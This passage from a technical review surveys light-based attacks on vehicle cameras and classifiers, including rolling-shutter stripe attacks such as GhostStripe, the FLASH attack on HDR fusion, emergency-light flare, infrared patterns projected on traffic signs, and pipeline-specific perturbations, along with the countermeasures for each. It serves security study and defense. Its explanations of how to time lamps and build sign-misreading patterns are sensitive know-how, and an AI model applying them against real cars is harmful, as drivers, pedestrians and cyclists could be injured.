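With a real mug and a phone camera, the results followed the exposure formula. About 94% of attacks succeeded at exposures of 1/750 s or shorter, and none succeeded at exposures longer than 1/250 s. In a separate test with varying camera angles and distances, the attack succeeded in 84% of 167 pictures at 1/2000 s and 72% of 194 pictures at 1/750 s. The attack weakened as the surrounding light grew brighter relative to the lamp.

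None of this work involved a vehicle. Sayles and colleagues expected attackers to use the method in low light or under controlled indoor lighting, for example against a smart doorbell. In their simulations, the attack was stable only while the object filled more than about a tenth of the picture. In the example camera, a 0.75 m sign fills that much only within about 3.4 m. This limit matters less if the car crops the picture to the sign before classifying it.

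Köhler and colleagues instead aimed a flashing laser directly into the lens, so their attack doesn't depend on any particular object. Each flash brightens a band of rows whose height is roughly

(exposure time + flash duration) / time per row

They tested seven rolling-shutter cameras, from cheap home cameras to a phone, and produced bands in all of them. A global-shutter camera, which exposes all its rows at once, showed none.

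To measure the effect on object detectors, they recorded bands from the surveillance camera in a dark enclosure and overlaid them on about 7 million frames of driving and surveillance video. Many narrow bands hid more objects than one wide band with the same total laser time. At an exposure of 200 µs, the most effective flash rate hid 51% of objects from Faster R-CNN and 82% from SSD, a faster but less accurate detector. With the longest flashes, the figures reached 65% and 90%. By the formula above, those flashes put some laser light on about 40 of every 72 rows, or more than half the picture.

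Köhler and colleagues found that longer exposures made the attack stronger within the range they tested, from 32 to 200 µs. Sayles and colleagues, who tested a different range, found the opposite. On the Köhler team's camera, 200 µs corresponds to only 11 rows, so the bands stay distinct while each row collects more laser light. The team expects the bands to smear into one another at the much longer exposures that cameras use in dim light.

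They also overlaid the bands on the wide-angle camera feed of a simulated self-driving car, with 50 baseline runs per scenario. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the attack raised the probability of a collision from 5% to 47% with Faster R-CNN and to 67% with SSD. When a cyclist crossed, it rose from 0% to 97% with Faster R-CNN and from 15% to 65% with SSD. Faster R-CNN had lost fewer objects per frame, yet the car using it hit the cyclist more often, so the per-frame figures did not reliably predict which detector would lead to more collisions. The simulations did not test whether an attacker could keep a laser on the lens of an approaching car, and the overlay did not model how the camera's automatic exposure or focus would react.

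### Why the stripes drift

At 30 frames a second, a new frame begins every 33.3 ms. A 1,000 Hz lamp completes 33⅓ cycles in that time, so each frame starts a third of the lamp's cycle further on than the last, and the stripes shift by 12 rows. The pattern repeats every three frames, so a classifier receives the stripes in three different positions, and a light signal that works in one position may have no effect in the next.

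The stripes shift each frame by the fraction of a cycle left over after dividing the lamp's frequency by the frame rate. This shift is a form of aliasing, the effect that makes wagon wheels in films appear to turn slowly or backward. At 990 Hz the lamp completes exactly 33 cycles per frame, so the stripes stand still.

A real camera's frame rate differs slightly from its nominal value. Köhler and colleagues give the example of a camera running at 30.0025 frames a second instead of 30. The 990 Hz stripes would then take about 12 seconds to drift by one full repeat, while a car passes a sign in a few seconds, so holding the stripes still in the picture is feasible. Placing them correctly is harder, because the attacker also needs to know when each frame begins, and the sign grows and moves within the picture as the car approaches.

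A driving system may combine results from several frames, so a wrong label that keeps changing is less useful to an attacker and easier to notice.

### GhostStripe

Guo and colleagues built their attack system, GhostStripe, to produce the same wrong label in frame after frame. A lamp near the traffic sign illuminates it, and a roadside rangefinder tracks the approaching car. The design has three parts:

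1. The light signal repeats once per camera frame, with a pause that makes up the difference between the length of the signal and the time between frames. This stops the drift.
2. From the car's position and the camera's specifications, the system calculates which rows the sign occupies, then stretches the signal as the sign grows.
3. A sensor on the camera's power cable detects when each frame starts, so that the stripes land on the sign in the intended position.

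The first version, GhostStripe1, omits the sensor. Its stripes stay in place but at a random height, so the attacker can't choose which wrong label the model gives. GhostStripe2 includes the sensor and can aim for a particular label, but someone needs access to the car to install it. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest repair shop could do this.

They tested both on a real road with a camera from the hardware reference design of Baidu's Apollo, mounted behind the windshield of a car. The camera could see the whole sign from 32 m to 10 m away. In the main test the car approached a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daylight, with the exposure at 1/1000 s. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, a longer journal version, report these averages for a white-box attacker:

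| Method | Frames misread | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

The first row is essentially the method of Sayles and colleagues. It fooled the classifier in more than half the frames, but the labels kept changing. Tracking mattered at least as much as synchronization, since GhostStripe2 lost more than half its effect without tracking. The 94% and 97% in the papers' summaries come from the best single runs of the two versions. Black-box attackers did almost as well with GhostStripe2 (82.4%) and somewhat worse with GhostStripe1, which caused errors in 73.4% of frames.

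GhostStripe2 was weakest at long range. When the whole sign first came into view, the classifier misread it in 78% of frames and gave the attacker's chosen label in 47%. Within 25 m, those figures exceeded 97% and 80%. Varying the vehicle's speed between 10 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference, but these speeds are slow even for city traffic. Guo and colleagues say that very high speeds may require a faster system.

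The camera suited the attack because its field of view, calculated from its published dimensions, is only about 27°. At that angle, a 0.75 m sign would be about 94 rows tall at 32 m and 300 at 10 m. An exposure of 1/1000 s spans 33 rows, which leaves room for a few distinct stripes even at 32 m. In a one-tenth-scale laboratory version, exposures of 1/750 s or shorter worked over the whole range, while 1/500 s worked only within the equivalent of 17.5 m. At 1/250 s, the sign never received the chosen label. The attack also weakened when Guo and colleagues fitted a second camera with wider-angle lenses, because the sign then covers fewer rows. In a car with several cameras, the telephoto camera that sees signs earliest would therefore also be the easiest to attack.

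The attack also lost strength in the laboratory as ambient light approached full-daylight levels. Guo and colleagues write that an attacker may have to avoid signs in direct sun, where illumination is usually above 100,000 lux. A sign with reflective sheeting, which many real signs have, was harder to attack at a distance in bright conditions.

The wrong labels were often dangerous, such as "priority road" in place of "stop". Some signs were harder to attack, and in a black-box setting GhostStripe1 never made the classifier misread a yield sign, perhaps because the sign's upside-down triangle is distinctive. GhostStripe2 was much less effective when Guo and colleagues ran the recorded frames through a second classifier that the attack had not targeted. GhostStripe1 kept more of its effect, probably because it did not depend on one particular label.

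GhostStripe causes signs to be misclassified but does not hide them. The detector that located the sign before classification worked about as well with the stripes as without them. Guo and colleagues also designed a version to make a detector miss the sign, but they tested it only in simulation, where it needed shorter exposures and distances than the attack on the classifier.

They also didn't test whether a car would drive through the stop sign. As far as they know, publicly available driving software responds to traffic lights but not to signs that its cameras detect while driving. Without such a test, it's hard to say how much a run of 83% wrong labels matters on the road.

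*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes an earlier laser attack that used the rolling shutter to make red traffic lights look green and green ones look red. Changing green to red worked better, and it is the less dangerous error because a false red usually causes a stop, while a false green can cause a collision. The attacker has to keep the laser on the moving car's camera and synchronize with it, so the attack requires both the aiming of Köhler and colleagues' attack and the timing of GhostStripe.

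### Countermeasures and their costs

A global shutter prevents the stripes. The attacker's light still reaches the sensor, but it brightens or tints the whole picture evenly. Köhler and colleagues point out that the laser attack then becomes ordinary blinding, which is easier to detect. In one of their comparisons, a simple check for sudden changes between frames caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the striped frames, with no false alarms. A global shutter needs extra memory in the sensor, which makes the sensor larger and more expensive. Replacing cameras in existing cars would cost far more.

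Randomized readout exposes the rows in a shuffled order, which breaks broad stripes into row-by-row noise. Much of this noise disappears when software later shrinks the picture. But neighboring rows may be exposed up to 30 ms apart. If the car is turning at 20° a second, the example camera's view shifts by about 22 pixels in that time, and upright edges become ragged. An ordinary rolling shutter spreads the same shift smoothly over the height of the picture, so a sign only leans a little. Randomized readout also requires new sensors.

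Longer exposure may need no new hardware, but it adds motion blur. During an 11 ms exposure, the same turn smears the picture by about 8 pixels, compared with less than 1 pixel at 1 ms. Guo and colleagues argue that automated vehicles usually need exposures below 1/500 s to limit this blur, so they don't see the exposure requirement as an obstacle to their attack. That conclusion is probably too hasty where flicker mitigation is in use, because engineers have already accepted some blur in order to see LED traffic lights. Neither Guo and colleagues nor the two earlier groups report a test with flicker mitigation switched on, which seems to be the most useful experiment still missing.

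Software can look for the stripes instead. Köhler and colleagues added a small network to existing object detectors, and it distinguished clean frames from banded ones with at least 98.8% accuracy and almost no extra computing time. However, they trained and tested it on the same kind of overlaid frames, so it may be less accurate on the road. Guo and colleagues' learned detector found every attack in synthetic images but only 73.8% in images from the road. A simpler program that searches for horizontal color boundaries found 95.9% of attacks on the road, with false alarms on 1.5% of clean images.

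Guo and colleagues combined that simpler program with an image generator that tries to remove the stripes, and called the system GhostBuster. After the generator processed misread road images, the classifier read 70.8% of them correctly. GhostBuster reduced the share of misread frames to below 20% in about half of the recorded drives. Detection and repair together take about 24 ms on a computer common in automated vehicles, just fast enough to finish between frames at 30 frames a second. Warning the driver requires only detection and may be the more dependable use of the system.

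Other cameras and maps can also help. A lamp timed for one camera usually fails against a camera with different specifications, but this offers little protection if the software gives more weight to one camera than to the rest. Detailed maps can supply a sign's meaning without using the camera image, but they are expensive to maintain and miss temporary signs.

Lengthening the exposure also helps a different kind of attack. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a spinning infrared display in front of a traffic sign. The camera captures the display's complete pattern only if the exposure lasts at least as long as the display takes to draw it. The attack therefore works at dawn or at night, when exposures are longer and GhostStripe's stripes would blur away.

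## Bright, flashing and infrared light

Light can disturb a camera without creating a pattern in the image, by saturating the sensor, scattering inside the lens, throwing off the automatic exposure, or disrupting the software that combines several exposures into one HDR picture. These effects often occur together, but they arise at different points in the sensing chain, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

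### Saturation, flare and automatic exposure

Each light-sensitive element can measure light only up to a limit, beyond which it saturates and extra light no longer changes the reading. Suppose the bright and dark parts of a sign have values of 100 and 60 in a picture whose highest value is 255. If a lamp adds 100 to both, they become 200 and 160, and the difference of 40 remains. If it adds 200, both become 255 and the sign turns into a white patch. Elements that receive little of the lamp's light do not saturate and keep working normally.

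Lens flare occurs when some of the light from a bright lamp scatters inside the lens and lands far from the lamp's image, as streaks, colored spots or haze. This can happen even when the lamp is just outside the frame. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) lists manufacturing flaws and microscopic scratches among the causes, and notes that lens coatings reduce flare without eliminating it. A shorter exposure can prevent saturation, but it doesn't help against flare, because it dims the flare and the object by the same proportion.

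When a lamp shines into the camera, automatic exposure can darken even the parts of the picture the light doesn't reach. It also reacts with a delay, because it relies on the brightness of earlier frames. Suppose a lamp makes the average frame four times brighter and the camera cuts the exposure to a quarter. The pixel value of a pedestrian at the edge of the picture then drops from 40 to 10, and it stays at 10 after the lamp goes off until the exposure adjusts. A slowly flashing lamp could therefore keep the exposure wrong much of the time.

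### How extra light can darken an HDR picture

HDR imaging should help with all this contrast. Some HDR sensors have several light-sensitive elements per pixel and can record bright and dark detail at the same moment. Others use temporal HDR, which takes several exposures in succession and merges them. Domeke and colleagues cite a commercial sensor design with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 ms. Temporal HDR involves three main steps:

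1. Capture. The short exposure keeps detail in bright areas such as headlights, and the long one collects enough light from dark areas.
2. Alignment. The scene may have moved between exposures, so software shifts them to match. One method reduces each exposure to black and white, split at its median brightness, and looks for the shift at which the results agree best. A flash that lights only part of the scene changes which pixels lie above the median, so the match can go wrong.
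3. Fusion. Software combines the exposures pixel by pixel, giving more weight to those that recorded the pixel well. It may then compress the result to the range of an ordinary picture, which engineers call tone mapping.

All of this assumes constant lighting throughout the capture. The lamp light in an exposure is the lamp's strength at the camera multiplied by the time its pulses overlap that exposure. A pulse can easily fall within the 50 ms exposure and miss the 0.8 ms one.

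The simplest kind of fusion blends the pixel values directly. The following example uses assumed weights for a dimly lit pedestrian. When the long exposure saturates, the software drops it and divides its weight between the other two exposures in proportion to their existing weights.

| Exposure | Weight | No lamp | Pulse in the long exposure only | Steady lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 100 | saturated, dropped | saturated, dropped |
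| 6.25 ms | 15% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 ms | 5% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Combined value | | 82 | 10 | 29 |

The pulse adds light to the scene but leaves the pedestrian far darker than before, because it ruins the only exposure that showed the pedestrian well, the long one, without brightening the shorter ones. A steady lamp also ruins the long exposure, but it adds some light to the shorter ones.

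Another kind of fusion first estimates the true brightness of the scene. It divides each pixel value I by the exposure time t and takes a weighted average:

estimated brightness = Σ wⱼ (Iⱼ / tⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

If a pulse adds brightness F to exposure k without saturating it, the estimate rises by F × wₖ / Σ wⱼ. Domeke and colleagues suggest that tone mapping may then darken the picture as if the whole scene had become brighter. But a steady lamp of the same average brightness would raise the estimate from every exposure, not just one, so this effect is probably not the main reason pulses do more harm than steady light. The loss of the long exposure is a better explanation. In principle, dividing by the exposure time compensates for a short exposure, but a reading of 1.6 is mostly noise and rounding error.

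### FLASH on eight camera platforms

In Domeke and colleagues' FLASH attack, the attacker flashes a lamp at the camera at a constant rate, without synchronizing the lamp to the camera or knowing how the camera combines its exposures. The researchers tested seven cameras indoors and an eighth, the comma 3X that runs openpilot, in a parked car.

The indoor tests took place in dim light, with the lamp and a target board each 2 m from the camera. Domeke and colleagues recorded with every camera under four conditions: no lamp, steady light with the same measured brightness as FLASH, flashes at random frequencies, and FLASH itself. They counted a frame as extremely darkened if it was at least 80% darker than the matching frame in the comparison recording.

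| Camera | Extreme darkening compared with steady light | Extreme darkening compared with random flashes | Median brightness compared with steady light |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% of frames | 24.9% | +214% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | −43% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | +318% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | +351% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | +159% |
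| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | −5% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, no HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% | −42% |

The effect depends on the camera. Three cameras mainly produced brighter pictures. Overall brightness hardly changed on the onn camera, but contrast between target and background fell by 49% compared with steady light. On the iPhone, half the frames collapsed while median brightness more than tripled, so the picture must have swung between very dark and very bright.

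The two highest rates sound more dramatic than they are because they compare FLASH with a scene lit by a steady lamp. In one comparison on the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11 with no lamp, 68 under steady light, 82 under random flashes and 9 under FLASH. FLASH left the picture slightly darker than the already dim unlit scene, even though the lamp was pointed at the camera. As a result, the Wyze camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten FLASH trials, but in none of the ten trials with steady light or the ten with random flashes.

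HDR fusion may not have caused every failure. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera was not using HDR, yet 27% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light. Extreme darkening was much rarer on this camera than on the two worst ones, which supports the HDR explanation, but it was the only camera tested without HDR. The manufacturers' software also gives no access to the individual exposures, so Domeke and colleagues could only infer what had happened inside the cameras.

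The attack needs a clear line of sight and little surrounding light. On the iPhone, FLASH changed the median brightness by about 60 units in darkness. At 27 lux, roughly the level of a well-lit street at night, the change was only 6 units, in the opposite direction. Moving the lamp from 2 m to 8 m reduced the change by 79%, and turning it away from the camera reduced it by 71% at 20° and 76% at 30°. In a simulation with a stronger lamp, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, a distance a car covers in 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h. In simulated daylight, the picture changed by less than 8% even at the closest range.

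### The parked comma 3X

For the driving test, Domeke and colleagues placed the lamp 3 m directly in front of the comma 3X, at a height of 1.5 m, and filmed a speed-limit sign, a traffic cone and a pedestrian while the car stayed parked. The lamp affected the cone most. In 23.0% of the 100 frames, the cone appeared at least 50% darker than with the lamp off. In the worst frame, its contrast with the background, measured relative to the variation in brightness within the cone and background areas, fell by 90.8%. But in the median frame, the cone was more than three times as bright as with the lamp off. The sign and the pedestrian never became darker, although glare spread over the scene around them.

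Openpilot's display also showed a green path on the empty road and a red, blocked path when an object stood in front of the car, but under FLASH it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues recorded only the display and the exported video, so they can't say whether the object detection, the planning or something else had failed. They also point out that FLASH doesn't affect radar or laser scanners, which might still detect an obstacle.

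The in-car comparison was weaker than the indoor one because the lamp was off in the control trials. Steady light from 3 m away might also have removed the path from the display. Some frames also contained a dark horizontal band, which pulsed light can produce through the rolling shutter alone. The test shows that a flashing lamp close to the camera can spoil openpilot's camera image, but it doesn't isolate HDR fusion as the cause and provides little evidence about a moving car.

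### Why HDR can also reduce blinding

Kühr and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used their test bench to show that HDR can reduce the effect of blinding attacks, in which an attacker shines a strong light into the camera. Four of the researchers, including Kühr, also worked on FLASH.

Both findings can hold because one concerns steady light and the other pulsed light. Under a steady lamp, every exposure records the same scene. With the exposure times above, the shortest exposure saturates only when the light is about 62 times stronger than the level that saturates the longest one, so it can keep detail that an ordinary camera would lose. Pulsed light removes this advantage by making the exposures inconsistent with one another. Sensors that record all the brightness levels at the same moment should keep the advantage in both cases, and Domeke and colleagues do not expect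 FLASH to work on them. These findings do not show that temporal HDR makes a car less safe overall, since drivers meet low sun and oncoming headlights far more often than attackers.

Domeke and colleagues propose checking the exposures before combining them. Their filter compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference. If an exposure differs too much, the filter discards it or gives it almost no weight, and the software builds the picture from the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes with a corrupted long exposure, the filter found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%.

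They ran this test in their own HDR software, because commercial cameras don't give access to the separate exposures. They corrupted only one exposure, the long one. The unoptimized program needed about 109 ms per picture, longer than three frames at 30 frames a second. More fundamentally, discarding a bad exposure cannot replace the detail that only that exposure would have captured. In the worked example, the pedestrian was dark because the software had already dropped the saturated exposure. The filter can help when a corrupted exposure would otherwise affect the result, but it might also reject good exposures when the light changes for ordinary reasons, such as a passing car's headlights.

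Domeke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that randomly shifting the start of each exposure might make it harder for a lamp flashing at a constant rate to hit the same exposure repeatedly.

### Emergency lights and PaniCar

Flashing lights can interfere with recognition software even without an attacker. Feldman and colleagues began with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles while the Autopilot driver-assistance system was engaged, and asked whether the flashing lights could have affected the recognition software. They call the effect they found PaniCar, and earlier called it EpileptiCar.

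Feldman and colleagues mounted emergency lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with seven driver-assistance cameras. Two belonged to cars that can steer and control their speed under supervision, a Tesla Model 3 and a model from an unnamed manufacturer. The other five were add-on devices from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They then ran four public object detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the recordings.

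In one Tesla recording, the lights were off for 15 seconds and on for another 15. The detectors' confidence that the picture contained a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times dropping below 0.4 for three of the detectors. SSD's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03 between two frames from the Tesla camera, though that pair is extreme and the score recovered between dips. Even so, a detector that ignores everything below 0.5, for example, would repeatedly fail to detect the car.

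In the laboratory, a light sensor measured one set of blue lights flashing about 1.3 times a second. The scores of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate, which is good evidence that the lights caused the dips. This rate also distinguishes PaniCar from FLASH, because each cycle lasts about 770 ms, so all the exposures of an HDR frame will usually record nearly the same light.

Feldman and colleagues attribute the dips to flare, which changes the colors of the car in the picture. They compared the color distributions of the two Tesla frames and found a clear difference. That comparison alone can't distinguish flare from saturation or a change in exposure, because both would also alter the colors.

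Some lights reduced detection confidence far more than others. In footage from the AZDOME camera, Faster R-CNN detected the car with at least 0.9 confidence in 90% of frames when the lights were blue. With a set of red and blue lights, 20% of the confidence scores were below 0.4.

Darkness made the effect much worse. Feldman and colleagues filmed a car from 5 m away with a phone, every 15 minutes as night fell. With the emergency lights on, the lowest score from Faster R-CNN was 0.95 in full daylight and 0.59 in darkness. With the lights off, the scores stayed high at every light level. Many systems would still count a score of 0.59 as a detection, so they might have detected the car throughout this test.

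Tracking software did not solve the problem, although it links detections of the same object from one frame to the next and might be expected to bridge a short gap. When Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN, the confidence dipped in the same way with each.

These results don't show why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors, crash footage or the investigators' technical findings, and they say their results may not match the real causes. Reports have named distracted drivers as a primary cause. The study also can't explain why radar failed to detect the parked vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told the researchers it knew that, under certain circumstances, some driver-assistance systems "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present", but it did not confirm the flare explanation.

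### Caracetamol

Existing programs for removing lens flare did not help much when Feldman and colleagues tried four of them on YouTube footage of emergency vehicles. Faster R-CNN's average confidence fell from 0.63 on the original frames to 0.59 or lower after flare removal. These programs are designed to make pictures look better to people, which evidently does not necessarily help a detector. Three of the four also needed at least 40 ms per frame.

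The researchers' own defense, Caracetamol, processes each frame along two routes:

1. A neural network removes the flare, and a retrained copy of the car's detector examines the cleaned frame.
2. The original detector examines the untouched frame, so that the system doesn't lose anything it would have found before.
3. The software combines the two sets of detections.

Photographs of emergency lights at night are scarce, so Feldman and colleagues added artificial lights to about 27,500 nighttime driving pictures and retrained the detectors on them. The table gives the average confidence on the YouTube footage for the better of their two retraining methods.

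| Detector | Original | Flare removal only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

For Faster R-CNN, retraining produced almost all of the gain, and a carmaker could retrain the detector without adding anything to the software in the car. YOLOv3 needed both parts. Its scores became much steadier, and the share above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%. But the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a system with a high threshold would detect fewer cars. These results measure only confidence, not how often the retrained detectors report cars that aren't there.

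On a desktop graphics processor, flare removal and one detector together took 26 ms per frame with YOLOv3 and 37 ms with Faster R-CNN. The complete design also runs the original detector, which requires more time or hardware.

### Why cameras record infrared light

People can see light up to a wavelength of roughly 700 nanometers, where deep red gives way to infrared. The silicon in ordinary camera sensors responds up to about 1,100 nanometers, and the dyes in the sensor's color filters let much of the near-infrared light through. An infrared lamp can therefore change the colors in the picture without people nearby noticing.

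Most consumer cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light before it reaches the sensor. Vehicle cameras often lack one, according to Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They say this is partly to save money and partly because infrared light helps cameras see at night, for example when finding lane markings.

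Ordinary windshield glass blocks little infrared light. Heat-absorbing glass contains more iron, which absorbs infrared, and some windshields have a thin metallic coating that reflects it, though manufacturers may leave a gap in the coating in front of the camera or other sensors. The fraction of light that reaches the sensor is the fraction the windshield passes multiplied by the fraction the filter behind it passes. If the windshield passes 60% of the attacker's light and the filter passes 1%, 0.6% reaches the sensor. With the windshield alone, the attacker could make up for the loss with a lamp about 1.7 times as strong.

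### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

Earlier infrared attacks were fairly crude. In 2021, Wang and colleagues used infrared LEDs to imitate traffic lights. In 2024, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues described in *Invisible Reflections* how an infrared laser can project large spots onto a sign, visible to the camera but not to people. According to Zimmer and colleagues, the laser could make a model misread the sign but could not determine which wrong label it produced. Laser light also leaves a characteristic grainy speckle in the picture, which Sato and colleagues used to detect the attack.

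Zimmer and colleagues replaced the laser with an ordinary infrared lamp that shines through a printed transparent film. The film casts a pattern of square shadows on the sign. The squares keep their normal colors in the camera's picture, while infrared light shifts the colors of everything around them. To predict the shift, they measured signs with and without the lamp and used the relation

new value = old value + ρ × old red value

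for each color channel. The factor ρ is largest for the red channel and shrinks as the surrounding light gets brighter.

A program then searches for a pattern by trial and error. It starts with randomly placed squares, moves some of them, and runs the classifier to get its scores. If the wrong label's score has risen, the program keeps the change. It moves many squares in early rounds and only a few in later ones. This is a black-box attack, but it requires the model's scores. The program also uses expectation over transformation, simulating changes in distance, angle, brightness and motion blur.

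For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues placed the lamp 2 m from a real sign. Most recordings came from a small Raspberry Pi camera without an infrared filter. The results outdoors were as follows, at about 1,000 lux in the stationary test:

| Attack | Stationary, share of ten patterns | 10 km/h, share of frames | 30 km/h, share of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
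| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign hidden from the detector | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

In the moving tests, the camera was mounted at the rear-view mirror and the car approached the sign from 30 m. The headlights made no significant difference in tests at 4 to 9 m. With a second camera, of a type used in automated-driving research, nine out of ten patterns caused the sign to be misread.

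Bright daylight is a serious obstacle to the attack. In digital tests with a simulated lamp of constant strength, the success rate for making a detector misread a speed limit as the lowest one fell from 96% at 10 lux to 92% at 2,000 lux, 41% at 4,000 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux. Hiding a sign was easier and still worked in 56% to 85% of cases at 5,000 lux, depending on the detector. Midday light is several times brighter than 5,000 lux, so the attack suits dusk, deep shade and night, as does the spinning infrared display from the previous section.

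The researchers trained their own models on public collections of traffic signs. Patterns made for one classifier fooled a different one in 56% to 77% of digital tests. A production system might combine the camera with map data, which Zimmer and colleagues exclude from their main scenario. It might also use a camera with a filter that would block the pattern before the sensor recorded it.

One proposed defense for cameras without an infrared filter is to count the separate shapes in the image of a sign, since the projected squares add many edges. This reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% on stationary images, but 25.3% of attacks still succeeded in the moving car, where signs are often small and blurred. A filter would be more reliable but would worsen night vision. Security cameras often have a filter that moves aside after dark. A similar mechanism in a car could block the attack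 at dusk but would leave the camera exposed at night.

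## Image signal processing and resizing

After the sensor, an adversarial signal passes through the image signal processor (ISP). *FreqAdapt* (2026), a study of object detection from raw images, lists the ISP's typical steps as demosaicing, white balance, color correction, tone mapping, denoising, sharpening and gamma correction, and notes that errors can build up from one step to the next. Cropping and resizing usually come last. The order varies between manufacturers, and some sensors do part of the processing on their own chip.

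### What each step does to a pattern

Demosaicing estimates the two color values missing at each pixel. A Bayer sensor measures red at only one position in four, so it records color more coarsely than brightness. Details several pixels wide pass almost unchanged, but very fine ones can change color. Suppose a surface has black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide in the image. Red filters sit in every second column and blue filters in the columns between them. If the white stripes fall on the red columns, every red reading is high, every blue reading is low and half the green readings are high. Simple interpolation then produces a roughly orange area, and moving the stripes by one pixel makes it bluish.

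Lens blur usually softens such fine stripes, and many ISPs try to correct false colors, but the effect can still matter. Kühr and colleagues describe an attack by Niu and colleagues that disturbed object classification using moiré, the interference between a fine pattern and the sensor's grid. They rate that attack as high risk, partly because it needs only standard equipment. They also found no security study that covers the color filters. An automotive sensor with one red and three clear filters per block cannot distinguish green from blue, so a pattern that relies on that difference disappears.

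Denoising averages each pixel with its neighbors. The bilateral filter, a common denoising method, gives most weight to neighbors of similar brightness, which smooths small differences and preserves strong edges. A pattern that changes a surface's brightness by 3 levels out of 255 is about as strong as noise and largely disappears, while a black sticker on a white sign remains. Sharpening exaggerates the remaining edges and can add bright or dark rims around them.

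White balance multiplies each color channel by a single factor so that gray surfaces look gray under the current light. It doesn't alter a pattern's shape. Color correction mixes the channels, often in a way that strengthens colors, so it can make a faint color pattern stronger. For example, under an assumed rule of new red = 1.6 × red − 0.4 × green − 0.2 × blue, a gray pixel keeps its red value, but a pixel with red at 110 and green and blue at 100 gets a red value of 116.

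A common tone correction curve raises each brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2, which expands differences between dark values and compresses those between bright ones. In an image with 256 levels, dark values of 0.01 and 0.02 end up about 12 levels apart, while bright values of 0.80 and 0.81 end up only about 1 level apart. The same faint pattern may therefore gain contrast in shadow and vanish on a sunlit sign.

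Cropping removes everything outside the chosen area and leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. It can help an attacker if it replaces resizing. When software shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, a sign 30 pixels wide shrinks to 10. If the software instead cuts out the central 640 pixels, the sign keeps all 30, along with any fine detail printed on it.

The effect of resizing depends on the method. Area averaging replaces each block of pixels with its mean, which removes fine patterns and keeps coarse ones. Nearest-neighbor scaling copies only one pixel from each block, so fine stripes can keep their full contrast but appear with the wrong width, or turn into a solid color.

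### Fooling one camera and not another

If each ISP alters patterns in its own way, an attacker might be able to design a signal that works on only one of them. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* with two hardware ISPs they describe as automotive, the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2. They also tested two simple software ISPs, one that only demosaics and one that also applies a bilateral filter.

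An attacker can feed raw data into a closed hardware ISP and look at the picture that comes out, but can't calculate how a small change in the raw data would affect the model's answer. Phan and colleagues worked around this in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network on pairs of raw images and finished pictures until it imitated the ISP. Unlike the real ISP, the network has a gradient that a program can compute.
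2. The imitation looked right but often gave poor directions for an attack. They therefore altered the images they wanted to attack, ran the altered versions through the real ISP and trained the network further on the results.
3. They optimized a perturbation δ of the raw image x by minimizing

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

Here f is the target camera's stand-in ISP followed by the classifier, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and each fᵢ is another camera with the same classifier. The first term rewards getting the classifier to output t for the target camera. The second penalizes any change in the classifier's output for the other cameras.

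For the test, the researchers displayed 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, on a monitor and photographed them with a camera on a tripod. They added the perturbation to the captured raw data and ran the result through each ISP. Software then shrank the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels for the classifier.

The following table shows the results without the second term, when each signal was designed for one ISP with no attempt to spare the others. Where a signal was tested on the ISP it was designed for, the figure is the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label. For the other ISPs, it is the share that received any wrong label.

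| Signal designed for | On Myriad 2 | On Mali-C71 | On demosaicing with filter | On demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Demosaicing with filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

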